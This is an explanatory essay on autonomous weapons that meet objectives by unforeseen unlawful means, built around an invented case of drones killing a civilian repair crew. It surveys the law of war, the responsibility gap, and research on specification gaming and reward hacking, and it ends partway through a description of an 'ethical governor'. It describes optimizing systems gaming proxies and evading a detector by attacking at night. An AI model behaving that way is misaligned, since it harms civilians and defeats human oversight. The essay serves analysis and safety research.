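# Autonomous weapons that meet their objective by unforeseen unlawful means, and who is responsible

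## Optimizing weapons, the rules of war and the question of responsibility

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The simplest, such as landmines, are old. Newer designs can compute their own way to a goal, and may reach it by an effective but unlawful method that no designer or commander considered. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the commander who sent the weapon, or the state behind her, is then responsible for the result.

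In an invented example, the radar case, a commander wants to fly aircraft over a district that enemy radars watch. She sends in a group of armed drones that can stay there for a week, out of contact for most of it, with software whose only task is to maximize the number of minutes the radars are silent. The radars draw their power from the district's grid. The software predicts that destroying a radar truck would silence them for 90 minutes, because the enemy has spares. Destroying a substation would silence them for 360 minutes, until a crew repairs it. Destroying the substation and then killing the crew would silence them for 2,400 minutes, because the other crews would stop coming to work. So the drones destroy the substation and kill the crew, and the aircraft fly safely. The dead were civilian employees of the electricity company, the drones' cameras identified them correctly, and nothing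 malfunctioned. Neither the programmers nor the commander had thought about repair crews.

### Fixed rules, search and learning

Most autonomous weapons in service work on a simpler principle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon fires when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of, say, a type of military vehicle. Such a weapon follows a fixed rule. It will wrongly fire on a civilian truck that matches the profile, but its errors are all of this kind, and if the rule is simple, an engineer can read it beforehand.

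An optimizing weapon estimates how well each available action would achieve its objective and takes the action with the highest estimate. The objective is the quantity or goal that designers build or train a system to maximize. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a score, engineers call it the reward function. The drones choose the action *a* with the largest E[*M* | *a*], the expected number of silent minutes given that action. They choose to attack the crew because the estimate for that action is 2,400 minutes, compared with 90 and 360 for the alternatives, although nobody wrote an instruction to attack the crew.

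A system can arrive at such a choice in two ways. A system that searches uses a model of its surroundings to compare possible plans at the moment of use. Its programmer may be able to read every line of the code and still not know what it will do, much as the author of a chess program cannot name its next move. A system that learns adjusts itself to examples or to a score, and its programmer has even less control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) traces this loss of control in stages. In an ordinary program, the programmer can inspect and correct each statement. In a neural network, the knowledge is held in many numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so people can only feed it test cases and watch. Reinforcement learning improves a system through its errors and may continue after the system enters service, in which case the system in use is no longer quite the one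 the engineers tested. The ICRC is especially worried about weapons whose functioning changes after activation, because users cannot limit the effects of a weapon they cannot predict or explain.

The radar case does not require the learning that Matthias emphasized. A fixed program can produce the same problem through search alone, given a good model of how the enemy repairs its grid.

Silent minutes are a measurable proxy for what the commander really wants, which is something like a sky that her aircraft can cross safely and a campaign that stays within the law. The enemy may switch its radars off and wait, which raises the score while the danger remains. Or, as in the radar case, the aircraft may be safe because the silence is real, but civilians have died to achieve that silence. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish the ideal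 specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Specification gaming occurs when a system meets the written objective in a way that defeats its author's intent. They report that researchers had seen this repeatedly in experiments. They also give an animal example, a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handlers gave it fish for bringing them litter. It hid the litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces to trade for one fish at a time.

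The radar case is unusual because the drones gave the commander the open sky she wanted, whereas the dolphin's trick left its handlers no better off. Whether the drones gamed their objective depends on whether she intended them to stay within the law. If she would have been quietly pleased with the result, "gaming" is the wrong word. Rudner and Toner suggest that anyone planning to use a learning system should ask what objective it has and what perverse behaviour that objective could reward. A commander who had spent an afternoon asking the second question about "maximize radar silence" might well have thought of the repair crews, so the outcome may have been foreseeable even though nobody foresaw it.

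### Whether it has happened

No one in this debate has cited a documented case of a fielded weapon doing what the radar case describes. Current use, as the ICRC describes it, is different. Armed forces typically aim autonomous weapons at incoming missiles, military radars and warships, mostly in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene, though mines do not. The ICRC also says armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and against what.

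One published report comes closer to the radar case in one respect. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Article 36, relays an account of weapons programmed to attack targets without needing a data link to their operators, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The radar case also requires a weapon that can attack while out of contact, but the report does not describe a weapon finding a new way to reach its goal. The only examples of that are imagined. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper for the advocacy group Encode Justice, describe a hypothetical weapon that must reduce enemy presence by minimizing the sound of gunfire and so attacks building sites and firework displays. In another of their scenarios, a weapon that keeps learning moves on from attacking enemy logistics to attacking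 bridges and power plants. These scenarios closely resemble the radar case and, like it, show only that such behavior is easy to imagine.

The absence of a known case is weaker evidence than it seems that none has occurred, since such an attack would be hard to recognise. To an investigator on the ground, the dead crew would look like victims of a mistake or an ordinary war crime. The investigator would need the weapon's objective and internal logs to tell the difference, and armed forces have little reason to publish either.

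### The rules on attacks

Most of the law the drones broke is in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Much of it also binds states that have not joined the treaty, as customary international law. The later argument relies on three of its rules.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A substation that feeds radars may pass that test, but that does not make its repair crew lawful targets. Under Articles 50 and 51, anyone outside the armed forces and a few associated categories is a civilian, doubtful cases count as civilians, and civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

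The argument that a repair crew takes a direct part in hostilities by restoring a radar's power is weak if the crew's lines also serve homes and hospitals. Article 61 of the treaty also weighs against it, because it lists "emergency repair of indispensable public utilities" among the tasks of civil defence. Civilians who do that work for a civil defence organisation, or who answer the authorities' call and work under their control, have specific protection. They lose it only if they commit harmful acts outside those tasks and ignore a warning, and working under military direction is not such an act. An ordinary company crew may lack this formal status, but its members still have the general protection of civilians.

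Proportionality is the duty not to launch an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Incidental harm is harm to people near a target, such as a night watchman at the substation, and the rule requires weighing it against the military advantage. The crew were themselves the target, so proportionality cannot justify killing them, whether their deaths produced 2,400 minutes of silence or 24,000.

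Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one least dangerous to civilians. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

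These duties presuppose a person who knows what the target is, and the commander in the radar case did not. The ICRC holds that before activating a weapon, she must be satisfied that any strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for every relevant change that is reasonably foreseeable. That is possible for a weapon with a fixed target profile in an empty stretch of sea, but close to impossible for the drones, because they might carry out strikes that nobody has imagined. The ICRC concludes that users must confine such weapons tightly, and it wants a new treaty to ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. On this view the commander's ignorance is no excuse, because it was a reason not to launch. The ICRC paper sets aside the question of how to hold users to account after a violation, which philosophers have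 taken up.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap, in Matthias's sense, opens when a machine does harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. His argument starts from the condition, taken from the philosophy of free will, that a person is responsible for what she does only if she has control over it. This means that she knows the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives based on them.

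Matthias argues that responsibility is easy to assign for ordinary machines because the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the user accepts those consequences by switching it on, and the maker is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. This division doesn't work for machines that learn. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor and makes him miss an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic, so neither the manufacturer nor anyone else could have predicted or prevented that particular delay, and it would be unjust to blame any of them. Yet Matthias thought society could not do without such machines,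 and concluded that law and morality would have to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

In a footnote, Matthias concedes that makers can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically. They may know, for example, that 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their best performance. He argues that this doesn't help to assign responsibility because it doesn't rule out error. This is too quick, because people are often held responsible for risks they knew only as frequencies, as a driver is for speeding past a school. If statistical foresight is enough for responsibility, much of the responsibility gap he describes disappears.

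*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to war and recognizes this difficulty. Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and signalled their surrender. The machine does this for reasons, not through a targeting error. One reason might be that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, which is the sort of reason an optimizer would have. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because this is owed to both the enemy and the families of the dead. He then considers who that could be.

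The programmers cannot fairly be held responsible unless they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that the weapon could choose wrongly, the buyers accepted the risk. The more a system learns from its own experience, the less its choices can be traced to the people who built it. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

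Sparrow takes more seriously the case for holding the commanding officer responsible. Armed forces already hold an officer who fires long-range artillery responsible for the shells that land wide, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. Sparrow grants that this comparison might be close enough if a weapon's autonomy were only unpredictability. But he argues that an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and the orders it receives influence its actions without determining them, so past some point it becomes unfair to hold an officer responsible for choices he did not control.

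Sparrow also argues that the machine cannot be responsible. In his view, being responsible means being a fit object of punishment, and punishment must make its object suffer in a way that others could pity or regret. People could dismantle the aircraft, but that would not punish it. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own and outside their commanders' control but cannot fairly be blamed. Matthias thought society could not give up learning machines. Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy these weapons at all, because doing so would be unjust to the victims if nobody is held responsible, or to the officer if he is.

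Matthias's version depends only on unpredictability, which the artillery comparison threatens. Sparrow's version depends on the machine choosing in some fuller sense than a calculator does, and he admits that the nature of this choosing "must remain somewhat mysterious". The drones ranked three numbers, so it is doubtful that they choose in this sense. Sparrow thought the weapons of his day were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

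*The Accountability Horizon*, a recent preprint (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), sets four conditions for any scheme that assigns responsibility among people and machines: nobody bears responsibility without having contributed causally, nobody's share exceeds what they could have predicted, at least one party bears a real share, and the shares together cover the whole outcome. Within their model, Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that no scheme can meet all four once the machines' autonomy passes a certain threshold and humans and machines influence one another in a loop. Suppose, for illustration, that the designers could have foreseen a tenth of what happened and the commander three tenths. If their shares are limited to what they could have foreseen, those shares add up to at most four tenths, and nobody is responsible for the rest. The proof depends mainly on the second condition, which anyone who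 thinks a person can be fully responsible for what she could not predict will reject. Drones that are out of contact for most of a week also may not form the required loop.

A no-gap argument, which holds that some human or institution is responsible after all, has to deny a step in this reasoning. It may deny that responsibility requires foreseeing the particular event, that the deployer lacked control when she decided to launch, or that a machine's output is a choice in any sense that could displace hers. It may also place the responsibility on the state. These replies work best for weapons that fail. An officer who accepts that shells may land wide has at least pictured that outcome. The commander in the radar case had perhaps pictured her drones missing, or mistaking a lorry for a radar, but she had not pictured them succeeding by killing a repair crew to keep the power off. Even Matthias's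 rule for ordinary machines gives an uncertain answer. The drones worked as specified, which points to the user, but the specification named a goal and left out the method, so it never gave her the control that was supposed to justify blaming her. On the other hand, she sent a weapon that computes its own methods, and part of the appeal of such a weapon is that it may find one she would miss. Much then depends on how broadly one may describe the risk she took, because she had considered that the drones might attack someone they should not, but not that they might kill a repair crew for this purpose.

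## Mathematical results on pursuing an imperfect objective

Whether the commander should have expected something like the attack on the repair crew depends on how hard the drones searched for a plan and how often unlawful plans score well. Mathematics helps a good deal with the first question. On the second, it gives reasons to expect that an imperfect objective will rate at least some bad plans highly, but it can't determine how many such plans there are in a real mission, and much of the practical answer depends on that number.

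### How a search finds a rare plan

Suppose the drones' software draws *n* candidate plans independently at random and carries out the one with the highest estimated score. Suppose also that each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an unlawful plan that scores higher than every lawful one. The chance that none of the candidates is such a plan is 0.999^*n*, so the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.999^*n*. Whenever the software draws one, it picks an unlawful plan, because no lawful plan can outscore it. The figures below also cover the case where such plans are a hundred times rarer.

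| Plans compared | One in 1,000 is an unlawful winner | One in 100,000 is an unlawful winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

This is the simplest reason a stronger search makes a flawed objective more dangerous. If one plan in 1,000 is unlawful and outscores every lawful plan, a planner that compares 10 plans will nearly always choose a lawful one. On a computer 500 times as fast, the same code with the same objective can compare 5,000 plans in the same time, and it will nearly always choose an unlawful one.

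Nobody can say in advance which unlawful plan the search will find. It might be an attack on the repair crew, a dam, or a hospital whose generator also powers a radar. But it can still be almost certain that the search will find some such plan, just as a lottery that has sold most of its tickets is likely to have a winner, though nobody can name the person in advance. Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of foresight matters morally.

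Engineers already use this sort of search with language models in a method called "best-of-n", where the system produces *n* answers and returns the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can only return something the underlying system might have produced anyway, and that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how rare the exploit is and how large *n* is. If the drones' software never proposes an attack on a person, the search cannot select one.

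The result also depends on the plans being drawn independently, but real planners usually improve on good plans instead of drawing fresh ones. This could lead the planner to attack the repair crew sooner, since destroying the substation already scores well and attacking the crew is a small change to that plan. Or the planner could settle on a lawful plan and stop looking. Using the software on 500 missions with 10 plans each amounts to 5,000 draws, provided the missions differ enough that it isn't drawing the same plans each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a formula of the same form to systems that answer many queries, taking one minus the product of the chances that each query is safe.

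### Four ways a proxy can fail

The calculation assumes that some unlawful plans score well. One reason to expect this is that silent minutes are only a proxy, and proxies tend to fail when they are optimized. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and describes four variants. The military examples that follow are invented.

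*Regressional* Goodhart comes from measurement error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, *M* = *G* + noise, so selecting for a high *M* also selects for errors that inflate the score. A weapon that estimates the military value of 1,000 buildings and attacks the one with the highest estimate will probably hit a building it has overrated. If true value and error vary equally around their averages, and both follow a normal distribution, a building that scores four points above average is on average worth only two points more than a typical one. They regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly mild, because the top-scoring building is still a better target than most.

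*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization leads into regions where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal doesn't hold. Suppose analysts find that vehicles that often drive to the front are usually supply lorries, and a weapon attacks the vehicle with the most trips, which turns out to be an ambulance. The analysts may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary traffic, or the relationship may really be different at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, notes that this is harder to anticipate than the regressional variant, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it becomes more powerful.

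*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. If the drones count silent minutes with their own receivers, they can raise the count by flying behind a ridge, where the receivers detect no radar. The radars are still on, so the aircraft are in as much danger as before.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. For example, an enemy who knows that a weapon homes in on radar signals can put an old transmitter on the roof of a clinic. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In this effect, an agent with an incentive to raise the measure finds and changes a cause of it that the person who set the incentive had overlooked or treated as constant. This is close to what happens in the radar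 case, since the commander took the crews' willingness to go to work for granted. Unlike the people in the cobra story, though, the drones had no interests of their own, only the objective she gave them.

The harm from pursuing an imperfect objective depends heavily on the size of the rare errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the objective is the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, which makes huge errors extremely rare, harder optimization has only a weak Goodhart effect. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest-scoring options a higher score comes with a worse result. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change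 the kind of effect when both have thin tails, and they construct a case with heavy-tailed error in which optimization goes too far.

The radar case looks heavy-tailed. For most plans, the number of minutes the radar stays silent is a reasonable guide to what the commander would approve, but for a few it is hugely wrong. This is only an impression, since nobody has measured the distribution.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a family of systems that differ only in how strongly they favour the proxy. Under fairly general conditions, including a cap on the true reward, true performance either moves in only one direction as that preference gets stronger or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the "hacking threshold". A weapon could therefore perform better with each upgrade to its planner until one upgrade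 makes it worse.

### Objectives that rank plans differently

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when improving the score on a proxy reward can never make the result worse under the true reward. It compares policies, which are complete rules for how a system acts in every situation, by their expected total reward. Let *J*₁ be a policy's expected total under the true reward and *J*₂ its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies A and B such that *J*₁(A) < *J*₁(B) and *J*₂(A) > *J*₂(B), meaning that a switch from B to A raises the expected total under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward.

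Their main theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which may leave actions partly to chance. They summarize it as saying that two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant, meaning that it ranks no policy above another. The full theorem also allows two rewards to be unhackable if they put all policies in exactly the same order. Any other pair is hackable.

A small version of the radar case shows why chance makes the condition so demanding. It leaves out the attack on the crew and gives the drones three options: do nothing (0 silent minutes), destroy a radar truck (90) or destroy the substation (360). Suppose the commander ranks these in the same order but values them at 0, 80 and 100, because losing the substation also blacks out homes. As long as the drones must pick one of the three, more silent minutes always means a higher value to her. But suppose they can also toss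 a coin, destroying the substation on heads and doing nothing on tails. The coin toss averages 180 silent minutes, twice what the truck gives, but the commander values it at 50, well below the truck's 80. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy would have to be her own valuation on another scale, as Fahrenheit is to Celsius.

Their simplest proof generalizes this. If two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. Any other policy has the same true value as some random mixture of the best and the worst, and the same proxy value as some such mixture. If those two mixtures differ, a third mixture halfway between them is better than the policy by one reward and worse by the other, which contradicts the assumption.

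Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The result also holds among only the policies that score nearly the best, or among only those that involve almost no chance. It fails for a finite list of policies, where they show that some useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this last result, whose proof needs the extra condition that the policies' "visit counts" (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) don't all lie on one line.

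Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of two lawful plans that barely differ, just as it does if it favors killing the crew, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". So the theorem shows that almost any proxy for the commander's wishes could mislead the drones somewhere, not that it will lead them to a crime. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, who call a reasonably well-correlated proxy hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse, by the true reward, than some reference policy. This standard is more useful to a commander, because the reference could be what her own staff would have done that week.

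A system can also have a perfect objective but a wrong model of what its actions lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart to the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues for this case. If the system has a rich enough set of policies to choose from, its model will rank some pair of them the wrong way round, unless the model is trivial or its ranking matches the true one exactly. The paper also bounds how bad a reversal can be. If each step is worth at most one point and δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities at any step, the worst reversal grows at most roughly as δ times the square of the planning horizon. With δ = 0.001, that allows a reversal of about 0.1 points out of a possible 10 for a 10-step plan, and about 10 points out of a possible 100 for a 100-step plan.

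The actual reversal may be much smaller than this bound, but the bound is still a reason to worry more about drones that plan a week ahead than about a missile that flies for ten minutes. It is not relevant to the radar case as described, because the drones' model of the repair crews was accurate.

### Objectives that leave something out

"Maximize radar silence" omits the lives of electricity workers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study omissions of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine can't raise every attribute at once, and it keeps raising the ones in its objective.

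Suppose the commander values both hours of radar silence and the welfare of the district's civilians, but the drones' objective includes only the silence. The drones start with measures that do little harm and move on to worse ones, so *S* hours of silence reduce civilian welfare by *S*²/10 units. If she values a unit of welfare as much as an hour of silence, her net gain is *S* − *S*²/10. It peaks at 2.5 after 5 hours and returns to zero at 10 hours. By 20 hours she is 20 units worse off than if she had not launched the drones, though their score has kept rising.

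Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push a person's welfare below any chosen level, under two main conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute the objective omits must be able to fall far enough, and how far depends on the chosen level of welfare. The proof starts from the state that scores best on the objective among all those the person would still find acceptable. Lowering an omitted attribute from there frees resources that the machine can spend on an attribute in its objective, so some unacceptable state always scores higher.

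The condition about the floor matters in practice. If the drones in the example could never harm the civilians by more than 5 units, perhaps because they carried few munitions, they would stop at about 7 hours and the commander would still have a net gain of 2 units. The theorem describes where optimization ends up but gives no estimate of how long it takes to get there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, which they concede is hard when nobody has listed them. Or a person can revise the objective at regular intervals. Each revision brings an improvement if the machine wastes no resources, the person always picks the attributes that currently matter most, and the machine doesn't change the world too fast for the person to react. Drones out of contact for most of a week don't meet the last condition.

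*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends these results, deriving from five axioms that any optimized system will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation fails to cover. It argues that the problem grows as systems get more tools, because the number of things that matter grows faster than anyone's capacity to check them. This explains neglect better than it explains the radar case. A planner that ignores the night watchman at the substation has put too little effort into sparing him, whereas the drones put effort into killing the crew because the deaths helped them meet their objective.

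Neth pointed out that a proxy may take account of everything a person values and still be too simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports this criticism and answers it with another extension, which allows for such proxies. In one of the paper's models, the world has a finite number of possible states, which people value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). If people rate no state as perfect, a machine that is wrong about the value of a single state can be catastrophic, meaning that enough optimizing power leads to the worst of the possible states. If people do rate some states as perfect, the machine has to be wrong about all of those and one more to be catastrophic.

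Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. The machine assigns the same values to the first three but 1 to the collision. One standard model of optimization makes the probability of each setting proportional to *e*^(*kv*), where *v* is the machine's valuation and *k* its optimizing power. At *k* = 0 all four settings are equally likely, so the trains collide 25% of the time. The formula gives a collision probability of 31% at *k* = 1, 70% at *k* = 10 and 99% at *k* = 50, though the machine's values stay the same. With a million states instead of four, the machine could value 999,999 of them correctly, pass almost any random check, and still end in the collision.

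Cross and colleagues prove that such a valuation can exist but leave open how likely anyone is to build one by accident. They favour designs that limit optimization, such as Taylor's 2016 "quantilizer", which chooses from the best-scoring share of options instead of always taking the top one. In the search calculation, where one plan in 1,000 is an unlawful winner, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of plans would pick an unlawful winner about one time in ten, however many plans it compared. That rate is far better than near certainty but still much too high for a weapon.

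Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, attribute the danger to objectives that, like "maximize radar silence", score only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. Their example is an AI system that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it will probably do little damage, because even getting a change accepted takes skill. An extremely capable system that pursues an imperfect score can do enormous damage. They prove that, under their conditions, a designer could make such an objective safe only by supplying an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives useful results.

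These results depend on the strong assumptions that the system knows its environment and that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless compared with the present one. A few drones over one district can't change the world that much. The milder point still applies, because the drones in the radar case had to be competent enough to work out what a repair crew would do after a colleague's death.

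### How common such plans are

None of these papers measures how often an unlawful plan beats every lawful one in a military mission, and the accuracy of the search calculation depends on that frequency. The frequency may be zero. A missile that can attack only warships in an empty stretch of sea, for example, has few unlawful options. The frequency may also depend on details of the order. If the commander needs the radars silent for only four hours and the score stops rising at 240 minutes, destroying the substation already earns the maximum score, and killing the crew adds nothing. Her actual order had no such limit, and the district was full of people whose work kept the radars running.

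People could try to estimate the figure by generating many plans and having lawyers grade them. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on best-of-n selection, shows that one graded pool is enough to work out how well a search of any size up to that pool's would perform. If the lawyers graded 1,000 plans, that result does not cover a search of 100,000 in the field. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to the risk at much larger scale, assuming that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, since next month's queries may be similar to last month's. An armed force has less reason to assume it, because its enemy will change its behaviour and the next district may have a different grid.

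## Rules of war as constraints and as penalties in a weapon's objective

The drones' objective in the radar case did not include the rules of war, so the obvious remedy is to add them. Engineers can subtract points for unlawful harm, train the system to keep such harm below a limit, or add a separate program that blocks any attack that would break a rule. The choice affects responsibility, because a penalty or a limit can commit its designers to accepting some unlawful killing, whether or not they notice.

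### Penalties

To add a penalty, the designers write a program that detects unlawful harm and choose a number of points, *L*, to subtract whenever it registers any. For each plan, the drones estimate the silent minutes it would bring and the chance *p* that the detector would register unlawful harm. They choose the plan with the highest minutes minus *pL*.

Killing the crew brings 2,400 silent minutes and destroying the substation alone brings 360, so killing the crew adds *G* = 2,040 minutes. If destroying the substation carries no penalty, the drones will kill the crew whenever *G* is greater than *pL*.

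| Chance of detection | Penalty | Score for killing the crew | Score for the substation alone | Drones' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | −7,600 | 360 | Substation alone |
| 50% | 10,000 | −2,600 | 360 | Substation alone |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,400 | 360 | Kill the crew |
| 10% | 30,000 | −600 | 360 | Substation alone |

A penalty of 10,000 points works if the detector catches every killing, but not if it misses nine in ten. The penalty also rewards concealment. If the detector relies on the drones' own cameras, which register half of all deaths by day and a tenth at night, the drones will attack the crew at night without being told to hide anything.

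A much larger penalty can stop the drones from making lawful strikes too. At 1,000,000 points, killing the crew raises the drones' expected score only if the chance of detection is below about 0.2%. But detectors also give false alarms. If this detector wrongly reports unlawful harm in one of every 1,000 lawful strikes, each lawful strike loses 1,000 points on average, more than a truck or the substation is worth. The drones then do nothing all week, and the commander, who still needs the radars silenced, has a reason to ask for a smaller penalty.

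Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise fixed penalties in deep learning generally, partly on the grounds that sometimes no penalty produces the result that a limit would. In the radar example, suppose that destroying the truck does one unit of damage to civilian property, destroying the substation does two, and the commander will accept one. A limit of one unit leads the drones to destroy the truck, but no penalty does. If the penalty is below 180 points per unit, destroying the substation scores highest, and if it is above 180, doing nothing does.

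They also object that a penalty hides the decision to relax a requirement. Lowering *L* from 30,000 to 10,000 looks like routine tuning, and a lawyer could not tell from either number how many unlawful killings it allows. They accept penalties for soft preferences, where more of one good thing can make up for less of another, but the ban on attacking civilians isn't a preference of that sort.

### Limits on the average

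The standard way to write a limit into reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In its simplest form, the engineers look for the policy π that

maximizes E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ], subject to E[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

Here *r* is the reward at each step of a mission, such as silent minutes, and *c* is a separate cost, such as 1 for an unlawful killing and 0 otherwise. E is again an expected value, or average, and *d* is the highest cost the designers will allow per mission. Many versions also give less weight to later steps.

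One common way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which Ramirez and colleagues use as their illustration. The penalty starts at zero. The engineers train the system for a while, compare its average rate of violations with the limit, raise the penalty if the rate is too high or lower it if the rate is below the limit, and repeat. If the limit is 0.01, the system kills unlawfully in 20% of simulated missions and each adjustment is 1,000 times the excess, the penalty rises by 190 points. Designers therefore choose the limit rather than the penalty, which is set during training. In one test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The method reached this target over a wide range of settings, but none of the fixed penalties that Ramirez and colleagues tried did.

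The formula limits only an average, which is a problem for a weapon. With *d* = 0.01, it allows an average of one unlawful killing per 100 missions, even if the killing is deliberate. A policy that destroys only the substation in 99 missions out of 100 and also kills the crew in the other one averages 0.99 × 360 + 0.01 × 2,400 = 380.4 silent minutes. A policy that never kills averages 360, so the highest-scoring policy uses up its whole allowance.

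The law has no such allowance. It requires each attack to distinguish military objectives from civilians, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*. A crew killed on the hundredth mission had the same protection as the crews spared on the other 99. The limit is at least a number that a lawyer can read and reject, and anyone who approves 0.01 has accepted an expected number of unlawful killings.

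Because the cost can't be negative, meeting a limit of *d* = 0 means no violations, but only in the missions the average describes. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint met on training data may fail on new data. Repair crews in the next district may wear different clothes. The cost also comes from a detector, and unlawful killings that the detector misses count as zero. If it registers one unlawful killing in ten, a system whose measured cost meets a limit of 0.01 may kill unlawfully in one mission in ten.

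### Vetoes and the ethical governor

A run-time filter is separate from both the objective and the training. The planner proposes an attack, the filter compares it with a list of rules, and the weapon fires only if the filter allows it. The filter does not use the score, so no number of silent minutes can outweigh a rule.

The best-known design is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who built a prototype with colleagues in the late 2000s. The governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It stores prohibitions and obligations to attack in a form that a computer can evaluate. The prohibitions come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may fire. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Two people must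 approve any change to the stored laws of war.

When the robot proposes to fire, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks the statements against every active prohibition. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether at least one obligation to attack applies. If none does, the robot holds its fire, even though no rule forbids the attack.
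4. It looks for a combination of weapon and release position that will destroy the target with the least harm to others.
5. It blocks the attack if the remaining harm is too great for the importance of the target.

In the last two steps, the governor estimates proportionality. The prototype gave each weapon a chance of destroying the target and a radius within which it would hurt bystanders. Against a small convoy, for instance, a machine gun had a 2% chance of success and a bystander radius of one foot, whereas a 500-pound guided bomb had a 90% chance and a radius of 2,000 feet. A table set how much collateral damage the governor allowed at each of five levels of military importance: none at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. The designers called these values purely hypothetical.

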